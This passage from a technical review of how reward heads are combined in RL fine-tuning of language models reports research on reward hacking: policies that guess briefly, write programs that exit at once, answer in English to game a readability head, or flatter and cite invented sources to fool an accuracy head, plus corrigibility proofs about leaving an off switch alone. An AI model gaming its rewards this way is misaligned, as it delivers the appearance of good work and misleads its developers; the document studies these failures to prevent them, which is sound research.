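α₁ > α₃ + ½α₄ + Bα₅

α₃ > ½α₄ + Bα₅

α₄ > (2B/*c*)α₅

Here *c* is the size of an impact penalty, between 0 and 1, that must outweigh any possible gain on the task. With B = 1 and *c* = 0.1, weights of 34, 23, 22, 21 and 1 meet all three conditions. A lie lowers the total reward by 44 points, while the two heads below truthfulness can raise it by at most 23. However, an impact penalty of 0.05 lowers the total by only 1.05 points, and the task head can raise it by up to 2. The agent might therefore accept a side effect smaller than *c*.

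Under these conditions, Nayebi proves that the best policy always waits for approval, leaves the switch alone, tells the truth and avoids irreversible effects. It pursues the task only after meeting these requirements. These results follow closely from what the heads reward, so they depend on the heads measuring the right things. Corrigibility alone doesn't make the assistant beneficial, so to prove a benefit Nayebi also assumes that the human switches the assistant off whenever its action looks worse than shutdown, and that shutdown does no harm on average.

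Another theorem covers learned, imperfect heads and bounds the chance of a violation by a constant times the errors in planning and scoring. The abstract describes the scoring error as a mean-squared error, but the theorem uses the largest error on any possible history, which is much harder to keep small. If the truthfulness head rates a single possible lie as true, the combined score is wrong by 2α₃. The bound is then above 4, which is uninformative because a probability can't exceed 1.

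The extension to many rounds covers agents that create copies of themselves, as long as the copies inherit the same heads. It requires each safety margin to exceed

2(α₁ + α₂ + α₃ + α₄ + Bα₅) × γ/(1 − γ)

The margin for the impact head is always less than α₄, and the conditions on the weights make the sum in brackets more than 4.5α₄. The requirement can therefore hold only if γ is below 0.1. This means the guarantee covers only agents that barely plan ahead, valuing a reward in the next round at less than a tenth of the same reward now. Larger weights don't help, because they raise both sides of the requirement.

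Nayebi reports no training runs but suggests ways to build each head for a language model, such as checking facts against retrieved documents. Nayebi also acknowledges that reward hacking remains a risk if the heads are inaccurate. A priority order determines which head takes precedence when they conflict, but it can't correct that head's mistakes.

### The switch in Llama 2

An earlier rule put safety first for some responses and ignored it for others. *Llama 2* (2023) describes how Meta trained separate reward models for helpfulness and safety, because the tension between the two goals might confuse a single model. Each gave a score between 0 and 1, and a piecewise rule chose which one to use:

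- If developers had tagged the prompt as likely to draw out unsafe responses, the reward was the safety score.
- If the safety score was below 0.15, the reward was also the safety score, whatever the prompt.
- In all other cases, the reward was the helpfulness score.

Meta then converted the chosen score to log-odds, standardized it and subtracted a KL penalty. The table applies the switch to four invented responses to an untagged prompt.

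| Response | Safety | Helpfulness | Score used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe and helpful | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Needless refusal | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Unsafe, below the threshold | 0.14 | 0.90 | 0.14 |
| Unsafe, above the threshold | 0.16 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

The switch isn't a true priority order, because the unsafe response below the threshold still beats the refusal. It puts safety and helpfulness scores on one scale, although 0.14 for safety and 0.05 for helpfulness mean different things. The other unsafe response beats all the others because its safety score just clears the threshold, so the rule scores it on helpfulness alone.

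On Meta's safety test set, 89% of the responses the threshold flagged were unsafe (precision 0.89), but it missed 45% of the unsafe responses (recall 0.55). On untagged prompts, the unsafe responses it missed received their full helpfulness score. The tags partly closed this gap, but on tagged prompts helpfulness did not affect the reward, even when all the responses were safe.

### Gates

A *gate* pays credit for auxiliary heads only when the primary head is satisfied. Li and colleagues use this formula for two heads:

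R = R_primary × (1 + λR_aux) / (1 + λ)

where λ sets the size of the auxiliary bonus. When both heads are pass-or-fail, the reward has four possible values. The table compares them with a weighted sum that ranks the outcomes in strict priority order.

| Correct | Brief | Gate | Gate with λ = 1 | 0.9 × correct + 0.1 × brief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| No | Yes | 0 | 0 | 0.1 |
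| Yes | No | 1/(1 + λ) | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Yes | Yes | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Pass-or-fail heads often tie, so brevity can influence the choice among correct answers even without a tolerance. The gate differs from a strict order only for wrong answers. It gives them no reward, whereas a strict order still prefers a brief wrong answer to a long one.

This difference matters under GRPO. If no response in a group is correct, even a tiny brevity weight strongly favours a brief guess. Under the gate, all the rewards in such a group are zero, so the policy doesn't change. This wastes the group but avoids training the policy to guess.

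The gate can still discourage correct answers once most responses pass both heads. Suppose λ is 1 and a group has six correct and brief responses, one correct but long response and one wrong response. The long response receives a reward of 0.5, below the group's average of 0.81, so its advantage is −0.90. The wrong response's advantage is −2.33. Training discourages both responses, but the wrong one more strongly.

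Theorem 2 shows what the gate does in the simplified model where an equal-weight sum always ends at the easy shortcut. There, η is the chance that either action earns both points, and ρ is the chance that a serious attempt earns the primary point when it doesn't earn both. Under the gate, the serious attempt's average reward exceeds the shortcut's by

(1 − η)ρ / (1 + λ)

With η = 0.1, ρ = 0.9 and λ = 1, the difference is about 0.41. It stays positive even if serious attempts rarely succeed.

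Li and colleagues prove that GRPO's average update then drives the probability of the serious attempt to 1 from any starting policy, as long as η is below 1 and both ρ and λ are above 0. The proof follows the one for the sum, with the two actions swapped. A response that earns only the auxiliary point gets zero, the lowest possible reward, so its advantage is never positive.

The model's limits also apply here. If ρ is zero and η isn't, the two actions earn the same reward and the policy settles on the more common one. If both are zero, every reward is zero and the policy learns nothing. Convergence can be slow. With η = 0.95, ρ = 0.1 and λ = 0.5, one starting policy needed 1.2 million updates to put 99% probability on the serious attempt.

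The theorem covers pass-or-fail heads, and continuous scores weaken the gate. In the running example with λ = 1, A gets 0.56, B gets 0.24 and C gets 0.585, so C wins. A wins if λ is above about 1.33. B's accuracy score of 0.2 still lets it earn some credit for tone, so if more flattery raised its tone score to 5, B would win with λ = 2. Developers can prevent this by scoring accuracy as pass or fail. With a pass mark of 0.7, B gets nothing however flattering it is, and A beats C for any positive λ.

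A pass mark doesn't help if the policy can fool the accuracy head. The earlier answer D is wrong and cites an invented source, yet it passes the mark, gets the full tone bonus, and ranks ahead of A. Li and colleagues used exact checks as the primary heads in their experiments, and the gate kept accuracy at or fairly near the level of training on correctness alone.

### Can policy drift identify the head to trust?

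Developers usually know which head measures the main goal. When they don't, Li and colleagues propose training a copy of the starting model on each head alone for 300 GRPO steps and measuring how far each copy moves from the starting model. The head whose copy moved least becomes the primary head. They then discard the copies and start the main training from the original model. In their main experiments, each of these short runs used about 7.5% as many training prompts as the full run.

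The measure is the *reverse KL* per token. The trained copy writes responses, and the test averages the log of the ratio of each token's probability under the copy to its probability under the starting model. The *forward KL* instead measures the difference on text the starting model writes.

The direction of the KL divergence matters because many exploits are behaviours that the starting model almost never shows. Suppose training raises the probability of such a behaviour to 5%. If the starting probability was one in a million, the reverse KL over whether the behaviour occurs is 0.49. If it was one in a trillion, the reverse KL is 1.18. The forward KL is 0.05 in both cases, because text from the starting model almost never contains the behaviour.

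The table gives the results for mathematics, where the auxiliary heads rewarded either answers under 200 tokens or negative final answers.

| Model and auxiliary head | Auxiliary drift | Correctness drift | Ratio, reverse KL | Ratio, forward KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, brevity | 3.47 | 0.29 | 12.0 | 1.0 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, negative answer | 4.25 | 0.18 | 23.4 | 2.8 |
| Qwen3-4B, brevity | 4.18 | 1.01 | 4.2 | 0.2 |
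| Qwen3-4B, negative answer | 1.46 | 0.52 | 2.8 | 1.4 |

Selecting by reverse KL gave correctness every time. On programming tasks, where the auxiliary heads rewarded fast programs, the heads' reverse KL values differed by factors of 12 to 21. Selecting by forward KL would have given brevity for the larger model.

The margins on mathematics may be less reliable than they look. The correctness head is the same in both settings, but its drift for Qwen3-4B was 1.01 in one and 0.52 in the other. If repeated probes can differ by a factor of two, a lead of 2.8 isn't large.

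The brevity result also depends on dividing drift by response length. Li and colleagues do this to make probes comparable, noting that an auxiliary probe may end with nine-token answers while a correctness probe keeps hundreds of tokens. On the smaller model, a nine-token answer at 3.47 per token has a total drift of about 31, while a 300-token answer at 0.29 per token has a total of 87. The test would have chosen brevity if it had used total drift. Dividing by length could also favour a head that rewards padding, because longer responses spread the same drift over more tokens.

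Even a perfect measurement would show only how unusual a head's preferred behaviour is for the starting model. In the simplified model, a copy that always takes one action has a reverse KL of −log *p*, where *p* is that action's starting probability. Suppose the starting policy takes the shortcut 60% of the time and makes a serious attempt 10% of the time, the proportions Li and colleagues used when they tested fixed weights. The drift is then 0.51 for the shortcut and 2.30 for the serious attempt, so the test picks the wrong head. The gate would reward brief wrong answers and give long correct ones nothing. The policy would end at the shortcut, by the same theorem with the heads exchanged.

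Flattery and padding could pass the test if the starting model already produces them often. A head that gives every response the same score would pass too, because it provides no signal and causes no drift. A good head could fail if it rewards something the starting model rarely does. In Xu, Kang and colleagues' experiment, the policy trained on a pessimistic reward model drifted more than ten times as far as the usual one and still produced slightly better summaries.

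Li and colleagues acknowledge that low drift doesn't guarantee agreement with the true reward, and they assume that at least one head has no rare shortcut. Their auxiliary heads were simple programmed rules with extreme shortcuts, and the correctness head was always an exact check. The test would be most useful for choosing between learned heads, such as one for helpfulness and one for honesty, whose exploits may look much like ordinary responses, but their experiments don't include such a case.

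## Can weights that adapt during training keep every head moving?

A gate requires developers to name a primary head. If several heads matter, developers can instead keep the sum and adjust each head's weight. They can put the heads' scores on a common scale within each group of responses, or track each head's scores over the run and give more weight to heads that fall behind.

### Standardizing each head before adding

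GRPO adds the heads' scores and then standardizes the total, so the head whose scores vary most within a group largely determines the ranking, regardless of its importance. *MO-GRPO* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2025) quantifies this effect. If the heads are uncorrelated and the group is very large, the correlation between one head's scores and the final advantages is that head's standard deviation divided by the total's. For example, two heads with standard deviations of 1 and 5 give a total with a standard deviation of about 5.1, so their correlations with the advantage are 0.20 and 0.98.

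MO-GRPO standardizes each head within the group first and adds afterwards:

advantage = Σ (rᵢ − mean of rᵢ) / (standard deviation of rᵢ)

With two uncorrelated heads, each now has a correlation of 0.71 with the advantage. Multiplying one head's scores by ten or adding 5 to them changes nothing.

The rule is still a weighted sum within each group, with weights set by the spread of the scores. For a group of answers A, B and C from the running example, it gives accuracy about 1.58 times the weight of tone. Answer A, which is both sound and polite, ranks last, as it must whenever that ratio is between 1.5 and 1.6. All three advantages are within 0.02 of zero, so the policy learns almost nothing from the comparison.

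Ichihara and colleagues tested the method on translation into Japanese, with one head for accuracy (a learned metric called BLEURT) and one for readability. GPT-4o-mini, which was not used in training, compared the trained models' translations with the untrained model's. The table shows the runs with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model.

| Training | Accuracy score | Readability score | Win rate against the untrained model |
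|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.65 | 0.67 | 50.0% |
| GRPO | 0.60 | 0.90 | 35.6% |
| Dr.GRPO | 0.63 | 0.77 | 42.6% |
| MO-GRPO | 0.66 | 0.69 | 68.8% |

The readability head penalized difficult Japanese words, and the GRPO policy learned to avoid them by answering in English. MO-GRPO prevented this, but it doesn't always raise the scores. When Ichihara and colleagues paired a reward model that favors long answers with a head that rewards matching a reference length, both scores stayed close to their starting values. They regard this as the right outcome for two conflicting goals.

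*GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) arrives at the same formula from a different problem. If there are two pass-or-fail heads and one of two responses fails both, GRPO gives the responses advantages of 0.71 and −0.71 whether the better one passes one head or both. Standardizing each head separately and adding the results gives 1.41 and −1.41 when the better response passes both. (These figures use the *n* − 1 standard deviation.) GDPO then standardizes the summed advantages across the whole batch, so that adding heads doesn't make the updates larger.

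Standardizing each head's scores separately doesn't recover every lost distinction. The paper gives the example of three responses, two that pass only the first head and one that passes only the second, and says GDPO would give them non-zero advantages. But with equal weights, the two heads' standardized scores are exact opposites, so they cancel and all three advantages are zero.

In the mathematics experiments, one head checked the answer and the other gave a point for staying within 4,000 tokens. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, both GRPO and GDPO maximized the length score within about 100 steps, while correctness dropped. Correctness then recovered more under GDPO, and under GRPO it began to fall again after about 400 steps. On the AIME competition problems, the model scored 29.8% before this training, 23.1% after GRPO and 29.4% after GDPO. GDPO avoided most of the loss and cut the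 share of answers over the limit from 91.5% to 6.5%, but it did not improve accuracy.

Even when the heads have equal influence, the easier one improves first. Lowering the weight on the length reward to 0.75 or 0.5 made little difference for a 7-billion-parameter model. Gating the length reward, so that only correct answers could earn it, had a larger effect.

| Training of the 7B model | AIME accuracy | Answers over the limit |
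|---|---|---|
| None | 55.4% | 85.6% |
| GRPO | 50.2% | 2.1% |
| GDPO | 53.1% | 0.2% |
| GRPO with gate | 53.3% | 29.2% |
| GDPO with gate | 57.7% | 12.3% |

Only the combination of the gate and separate standardization beat the untrained model. The set has 30 problems, so each is worth 3.3 points. But GDPO with the gate also had the highest accuracy of the trained models on two of the other four test sets and was within half a point of the best on the remaining two.

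### Three signals that a head is falling behind

Standardization uses only the current group, so it can't tell whether a head has been stuck for a hundred steps. Yuan and colleagues, who documented the mathematics run in which accuracy collapsed under equal weights, propose a method that follows each head over time. It keeps a running average μ of each head's score and a running estimate σ of how much the scores vary between responses. From these it calculates three numbers per head:

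- *Shortfall* is softplus(k(μ̄ − μ)), where μ̄ is the average of all the heads' μ. It is large for a head that scores below the others.
- *Volatility* is 1 + λσ/μ, apart from a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. It is large for a head whose scores vary widely relative to their average.
- *Progress* is softplus(−k′Δ), where Δ is the latest change in μ. It is larger when a head is stagnant or getting worse than when it is improving.

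The function softplus(*x*) = log(1 + e^*x*) is close to zero for very negative *x* and close to *x* for large positive *x*. The method multiplies the three numbers and rescales the products so that the weights average 1.

Suppose accuracy averages 0.09 while format and length each average 0.95, so the overall average is 0.663. With k = 5, the shortfall is softplus(2.87) = 2.92 for accuracy and softplus(−1.43) = 0.21 each for format and length. If the other two weighting signals are equal across heads, the weights are 2.62 for accuracy and 0.19 each for format and length.

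These weights can favor a correct answer that fixed weights would penalize. In a group with seven short, well-formatted wrong answers and one correct answer that breaks both auxiliary rules, equal weights give the correct answer an advantage of −2.65. The new weights give it a reward of 2.62 and each wrong answer 0.38, so its advantage becomes +2.65.

The signals overlap. For a pass-or-fail head with pass rate *p*, the volatility σ/μ equals √((1 − *p*)/*p*), so high volatility just means a low score. If all three heads in the example were pass-or-fail and λ were 1, volatility would raise the accuracy weight further, to about 2.88.

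The table gives average scores for Qwen3-4B-Instruct on the three mathematics test sets. DRBO is an earlier adaptive method that uses one signal at a time.

| Weights | Accuracy | Format | Length | Average of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 55.9 | 25.6 | 56.4 | 46.0 |
| Fixed, equal | 37.5 | 94.4 | 94.2 | 75.4 |
| DRBO, favouring low-scoring heads | 43.5 | 97.0 | 96.9 | 79.2 |
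| DRBO, favouring fast-improving heads | 51.2 | 95.6 | 95.5 | 80.7 |
| Three signals | 60.7 | 70.2 | 69.3 | 66.8 |

Only Yuan and colleagues' method improved on the untrained model's accuracy. Its format and length scores were about 25 points lower than with fixed weights, because the policy wrote longer answers, some of which hit the token limit. This is a good tradeoff for a developer who cares mainly about correct answers, even though the average of the three scores fell.

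The size of the gain is uncertain. The team varied the method's settings one at a time, and the 60.7 came from the best of the 12 settings. The others scored from 54.5 to 59.1, and two scored below the untrained model. Removing any one signal lowered the score by about four points, but each setting was run only once, so differences of that size may be partly due to chance. All the settings scored at least 17 points above equal weights, a gap that is much harder to attribute to chance.

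Adaptive weights also improved results with other algorithms, raising accuracy from 52.5 to 57.2 under GDPO and from 54.3 to 57.8 under PPO. In question answering with sources, they raised Llama-3.1-8B's correctness from 37.4 with fixed weights to 65.7, and its citation quality from 81.0 to 85.4.

In open-ended conversation, where the plain sum already worked well, adaptive weights raised the average score over fixed weights by only 0.6 points for Qwen3-4B and 0.5 for Llama-3.1-8B. The same heads, taken from the learned reward model ArmoRM, both trained and graded the policy, so the test couldn't have detected overoptimization.

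### Weights based on remaining headroom

A head can be almost fully satisfied and still have a strong influence under GDPO. If seven of eight responses pass the format check, the one that fails gets a format advantage of −2.65, even if format has been close to perfect for most of the run. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered*, reduce this influence. They measure a head's saturation *s*, its average score in the batch as a fraction of the available range, and multiply its standardized scores by

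*w*(1 − *s*)^γ

where *w* is the weight that the developers chose and γ sets how strongly saturation counts. With γ = 0 the method is the same as GDPO. If accuracy averages 0.09 and format 0.95, γ = 0.75 gives accuracy about nine times the weight of format, and γ = 1 about 18 times.

The change can reverse whether training encourages or discourages a response. Suppose a response is two standard deviations above its group on format and one below on accuracy. GDPO with equal weights encourages it, but under the team's formula, the response's advantage turns negative once γ exceeds log 2 / log(0.91/0.05), or about 0.24.

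The team compared several adaptive methods on a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, with reward heads for correctness and length. Before this training, the model averaged 47.8% on four test sets and used 2,212 tokens per answer. GDPO shortened answers to 487 tokens, but accuracy fell to 42.6%. The saturation method, with γ = 0.75, reached 49.9% with 856 tokens. That 2.1-point gain is about the size of the variation between training runs, so the clearer benefit is similar accuracy at less than half the length. A method that sets weights by how much each head's scores vary came close, with 47.4% and 855 tokens.

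Saturation avoids the shortfall signal's comparison between heads' averages, but it requires a known lowest and highest score for each head. Programmed checks have these bounds, but learned heads usually don't, so developers would have to choose them.

### Rewarding new trade-offs

Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting*, propose two further methods. One keeps the developers' weights and multiplies the whole reward by a bonus when the latest version of the policy reaches a new trade-off between the heads. It measures this by *hypervolume*, which for two heads is the area of the score plot that past versions have already covered. If the best version so far scores 0.5 on both heads, it covers an area of 0.25. A new version with scores of 0.6 and 0.4 adds 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.04. The multiplier is

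0.5 + 1.5 × tanh(added hypervolume)

so it rises from 0.50 to 0.56.

The multiplier applies equally to every head and every response, so it doesn't change the heads' relative weights. It works more like a learning rate that rises after a success. In standard GRPO, dividing by the group's standard deviation cancels it. The reported GRPO results are mixed, as one would expect if the multiplier had no effect. Accuracy rose from 83.2% to 85.0% with one set of weights and fell from 83.2% to 82.5% with another. Under REINFORCE, a simpler algorithm in which the multiplier can matter, accuracy, length and clarity all improved with two of the three sets of weights.

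The other method is for developers who have no preferred weights. It uses each head's gradient to estimate how much learning from that head contributes to overall improvement, and shifts weight accordingly. Shortfall and saturation, by contrast, measure only how low a head's score is. Lu and colleagues report that the gradient method reached better trade-offs than fixed weights, in fewer training steps. In *Auto-Weighted Group Relative Preference Optimization for Multi-Objective Text Generation Tasks*, Ichihara and Jinnai also adjust the weights by each head's learning progress, and they test their method on advertising text.

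### Dropping criteria at random

Some evaluators are *rubrics*, lists of criteria that a judge model checks one by one. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) randomly leaves out about 30% or 50% of the criteria at each training step, but always keeps at least three. This is meant to stop the policy from relying on a particular combination of criteria.

Suppose a padded response meets six easy criteria out of ten, and a better response meets only the four hard ones. The full rubric always ranks the padded response higher. If three criteria are dropped at random, the better response scores higher in one step out of six. If five are dropped, it scores higher in about 26% of steps. Those steps push the policy toward the better response, but the padded response still wins most of the time. *Rubric Dropout* explains that dropping criteria adds noise to the advantages but leaves their expected direction unchanged.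 Dropping criteria therefore can't correct a rubric that favours the wrong response on average.

### Does a lagging head deserve more pressure?

Most of these weighting methods treat a low score as a sign that the policy has neglected something it could learn. A head's score can also be low because the head is noisy, because no response can score well on it, or because it rewards the wrong thing.

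Wang, Chen and colleagues tested the effect of noise by setting the length score of a random 30% of responses to zero. The responses had not become longer, but the length head now appeared to have room for improvement. If the head's true average score is 0.99, the corrupted average is about 0.69, and with γ = 0.75 its weight rises thirteenfold. Without this corruption, training improved correctness by 10 to 12 points. Corruption reduced the gain by 2.1 points for the saturation method, by 5.9 for GDPO, and by 10.2, almost the whole gain, for a method that weights heads by the variance of their scores.

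GDPO suffered even though its weights never change. Each group has four responses, and if all four are short enough but corruption sets one score to zero, that response gets a length advantage of −1.73, which happens in a large share of groups. Adaptive weights were less affected by the noise than fixed ones here, but each result comes from a single run, and the noise was applied to an easy head that the policy had nearly satisfied.

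Noise in a head that the policy can't satisfy could do more damage. Suppose a third head passes 1% of responses at random, while accuracy averages 0.5 and format 0.95. With k = 5 and λ = 1, the shortfall and volatility signals together give the random head a weight of 2.84, accuracy 0.15 and format 0.01. About 8% of groups of eight contain a response that passes the random head, and in those groups a wrong answer that passes it outscores every correct answer that fails it. If the head failed every response, it would do no harm under GRPO, because a constant score doesn't affect the advantages.

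A flawed head is the hardest case. In the running example, suppose the policy has learned to give the correct but blunt answer C. Accuracy averages 0.9 and tone 0.3, so the shortfall signal gives tone a weight of 1.79 and accuracy 0.21. The flattering but wrong answer B now scores far above the others. Once the policy switches to B, accuracy lags and the weights swing back, much as Lagrange multipliers do. The signal balances only when the policy gives B about 40% of the time. The heads' averages are then 0.62 and 0.74, which looks even despite the wrong answers.

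Repairing a flawed head may help more than changing its weight. In Ichihara and colleagues' experiment on translation into Chinese, 69% of the GRPO policy's outputs weren't in Chinese, and it won only 33% of comparisons with the untrained model. MO-GRPO won 72%. The team then changed the readability head to heavily penalize outputs in the wrong language. GRPO's win rate rose to 71.5% and MO-GRPO's to 74.0%, which removed most of the difference between them. Yuan and colleagues also warn that their weighting doesn't validate the rewards, and that biases in the heads can still affect the policy.

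### Which curves reveal exploitation?

Developers who use adaptive weights need to track progress with each head's unweighted score, because the combined reward can change with the weights even when the responses stay the same. With head averages of 0.09, 0.95 and 0.95, the total is 1.99 under equal weights of 1 and 0.60 under the weights of 2.62, 0.19 and 0.19. With random dropping, recording these scores requires no extra judge calls, because the judge still grades the full rubric in one call.

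The clearest warning is a primary score that falls while the auxiliary scores approach their maximum. The fall is more serious if it continues after the easy heads have levelled off, since a short dip can recover, as correctness did after dropping early in the GDPO run.

Separate averages may not show whether the same responses score well on every reward. If accuracy and format both average 0.5, the correct answers may all be well formatted, or none of them may be. Yuan and colleagues therefore also tracked the share of responses that failed on accuracy but got full marks for format and length. This share rose quickly under fixed weights and stayed much lower under adaptive ones. Average response length also fell sharply in the same fixed-weight run, and developers could have seen that drop without checking any answers.

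Extreme cases can reveal problems that averages hide. In Liu, Dong and colleagues' GRPO run, the average length score stayed nearly perfect, but the longest response in each batch grew sharply after about 400 steps, around the time correctness began to decline. One over-long response among 512 lowers the average length score by only 0.002.

None of these curves can show that a head is rewarding the wrong thing, because a head's score rises whether the policy is getting better or exploiting that head. In the Japanese translation runs, the readability curve alone would have looked like a success. The accuracy head's falling score was a sign of the problem, and GPT-4o-mini's comparisons confirmed it. Developers therefore need at least one measure that the policy doesn't train on, and need to check it during the run, while they can still change the heads.

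## Which rules hold up when they are tested side by side?

The experiments so far used different models, heads and measures of success, so the rules can't be ranked by comparing their results. Li and colleagues trained the same models on the same problems and changed only how they combined the heads. As in their drift tests, the primary head checked the final answer, and the auxiliary head rewarded either responses under 200 tokens or negative answers. Rewarding negative answers imitates a flawed grader, since only about 5% of the problems have a negative solution.

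Two Qwen3 models were trained on hard mathematics problems for 500 GRPO steps without a KL penalty, then tested on 1,498 other problems. The table gives pass@4, the share of problems solved in at least one of four attempts.

| Training signal | 1.7B, brevity | 1.7B, negative answers | 4B, brevity | 4B, negative answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 14.0% | 14.0% | 7.6% | 7.6% |
| Correctness alone | 48.1% | 48.1% | 63.4% | 63.4% |
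| Equal-weight sum | 13.8% | 2.6% | 22.0% | 4.1% |
| 0.9 correctness + 0.1 auxiliary | 20.2% | 4.0% | 21.3% | 61.6% |
| Minimum | 14.2% | 38.7% | 21.9% | 5.1% |
| Lagrangian | 14.0% | 3.5% | 22.2% | 4.0% |
| MO-GRPO | 15.1% | 3.3% | 21.7% | 2.1% |
| Gate | 45.3% | 49.4% | 58.1% | 63.2% |

The gate, which adds the auxiliary bonus only for correct answers, is the only combination rule that stays close to correctness-only training in all four columns. With the brevity head, it also made responses 33% shorter on the smaller model and 44% shorter on the larger one.

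The gate didn't eliminate short wrong answers. On the smaller model, 55% of the gated policy's responses were short, and about 70% of those were wrong. The gate doesn't reward short wrong answers, but it doesn't penalize them either. Single-attempt accuracy fell only from 31.0% to 28.2%, so most of these answers were probably on problems the policy would have got wrong anyway.

Li and colleagues also tried the log-sigmoid transformation, which collapsed like the sum. It had to, because with pass-or-fail heads the transformed total is the ordinary sum shifted and rescaled, and GRPO's standardization removes both changes. We therefore can't infer anything from this result about how the log-sigmoid performs on continuous scores.

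### Why the minimum and the small weight failed

The minimum rewards only responses that are both correct and brief. A wrong guess gets no reward, so the collapse under this rule is surprising. One way to investigate is to score the final policies under each rule, as the table below does for the brevity runs, using the published rates of short responses, correct responses, and responses that are both.

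| Rule | 1.7B trained on this rule | 1.7B trained with the gate | 4B trained on this rule | 4B trained with the gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal-weight sum | 1.119 | 0.832 | 1.207 | 1.143 |
| 0.9/0.1 weights | 0.239 | 0.309 | 0.280 | 0.465 |
| Minimum | 0.125 | 0.164 | 0.205 | 0.332 |

The collapsed policy earns more reward than the gated policy under the equal-weight sum. Under each of the other two rules, the gated policy would have earned more than the policy trained on that rule. Those two rules scored better behaviour higher, but training got stuck before finding it.

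The likely reason is that guessing without working is easy to learn first. The untrained 1.7B model writes a response that is both correct and short only 0.6% of the time, whereas the collapsed policy's guesses are right about 12% of the time. Once the policy mostly guesses, it rarely samples the short worked solutions that would score higher. The gate gives half a point for a long correct answer, so the policy can learn to solve problems first and shorten its solutions later.

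A theoretical result supports this explanation. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) prove that responses with a middling reward can gain probability and stall training for an arbitrarily long time if the policy starts out more likely to produce them than the best responses. They also find that rewarding partly correct answers can do harm when these are much more common at first than fully correct ones. Their proof covers a simplified policy with one prompt and exact gradients, so it shows that training can stall this way but doesn't establish that these runs did.

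With negative answers, taking the minimum of the rewards gave a reward so rarely that the smaller model's progress stalled. The larger model instead came to give negative answers 76% of the time. On most problems, every response earned zero, so wrong negative answers did not lower its reward.

The 0.9/0.1 weighting worked on the larger model with negative answers and failed on the smaller one. A small weight loses its effect in groups without a correct response, so the larger model may have avoided this failure by learning to solve problems sooner. Randomly dropping the auxiliary head also worked only on the larger model, which reached 48.8% single-attempt accuracy, compared with 2.8% for the smaller one.

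Li and colleagues varied the auxiliary weight from 0.1 to 0.5 to see whether a different weight would have prevented the smaller model's failure. Every run ended with nearly 100% negative answers and an accuracy of 2% to 3%.

### What the Lagrangian run tested

The Lagrangian method's poor results are only weak evidence against constraints in general, because the constraint described in the appendix is unusual. The policy maximized correctness while the auxiliary head had to average at least 0.5. A developer worried about exploitation would want a ceiling on the auxiliary head or a floor under correctness, and the experiment tested neither.

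Meeting the floor for negative answers requires getting some problems wrong. If half of all answers must be negative and only 5% of the problems have a negative solution, at least 45% of the answers must be wrong, so even a perfect constrained method couldn't exceed 55% accuracy on a single attempt.

The brevity runs are more informative, because the gated policies show that a policy can write short responses more than half the time and still solve many problems. The multiplier on brevity started at 0.5 and changed by 0.05 times the shortfall after each batch. Once every response was short, it fell by 0.025 per batch and reached zero in about twenty steps. The policy then trained on correctness alone but still gave nine-token answers at the end of the run. Removing the reward for a shortcut may not undo it, because a policy that no longer writes out solutions produces few good responses for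 correctness training to reinforce.

### Programs, larger models and a third head

The programming experiments used the same two Qwen3 models and 185 held-out problems. A program counted as correct if it passed every test. The auxiliary head gave a point for finishing within a time limit. The limit was 60 milliseconds in one setting, which some correct programs can meet, and 3 milliseconds in the other, which no correct program met. The table again gives pass@4.

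| Training signal | 1.7B, 60 ms | 1.7B, 3 ms | 4B, 60 ms | 4B, 3 ms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 17.6% | 17.6% | 45.9% | 45.9% |
| Correctness alone | 32.5% | 32.5% | 59.3% | 59.3% |
| Equal-weight sum | 9.6% | 0.0% | 35.0% | 10.8% |
| MO-GRPO | 14.8% | 1.6% | 37.2% | 12.3% |
| Gate | 35.5% | 33.5% | 59.5% | 58.5% |

With the 3-millisecond limit, the sum and MO-GRPO produced programs that exited immediately. With the 60-millisecond limit, 21.5% of the larger model's programs were correct and faster than the human reference solution under the gate, compared with 20.8% under MO-GRPO and 20.1% under the sum. The gate's advantage was mainly that it kept the slower correct programs, so the comparison depends on whether the developer wants those.

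The main result held for other model families when the auxiliary head rewarded negative answers. On Llama 3.1 8B, pass@4 was 92.6% after correctness-only training, 93.6% with the gate, 23.5% with the minimum and 7.5% with the sum. On the 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, single-attempt accuracy was 71.1% with the gate and 4.4% with the sum. The sum matched correctness-only training for most of that run before collapsing, so testing earlier would not have revealed the collapse.

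The results for brevity were less clear on these models. Both Llama models reached 76.6% accuracy when trained on correctness alone, but only 65.7% and 62.7% with the gate. Accuracy stayed above 60% on both with the Lagrangian method. On the 8B model, policies trained with the sum and the minimum kept accuracy between 55% and 62% by reasoning within the short limit. On the 30B Qwen3 model, accuracy was 70.8% with correctness alone, 66.3% with the gate and 57.9% with the sum.

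Li and colleagues also trained the smaller Qwen3 models with rewards for correctness, brevity and negative answers together. When the rewards were summed, the models first became briefer and then gave more negative answers, and accuracy fell below 2% on both models. With the gate, accuracy was 25.5% on the 1.7B model and 45.2% on the 4B model, compared with 31.0% and 50.3% when only correctness was rewarded.

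### How much the gate's lead proves

The team designed the gate it was testing, and some settings favoured it. The main runs cut responses off at 512 tokens. Untrained responses averaged 479 tokens for the smaller Qwen3 model and 497 for the larger one, so many probably hit the limit before reaching an answer. The cutoff may explain why the larger model scored lower before training, and it makes guessing more attractive early on. The brevity results were milder on the Llama and 30B models, which had limits of 1,024 and 4,096 tokens.

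A bigger limitation is that the test measured success with the same answer checker that the gate used. Correctness-only training optimizes that measure directly, so any rule that stays close to such training will do well. If the checker had a flaw, the gated policy could have exploited it and still scored well. Both heads were also exact programs, so the test did not cover the errors that learned heads make.

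### Tests with learned judges

Two comparisons used language models as judges instead. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) studied medical advice, using a judge model to check each rubric criterion separately. It trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO, keeping the criteria the same while varying how the judge's verdicts were converted into a reward.

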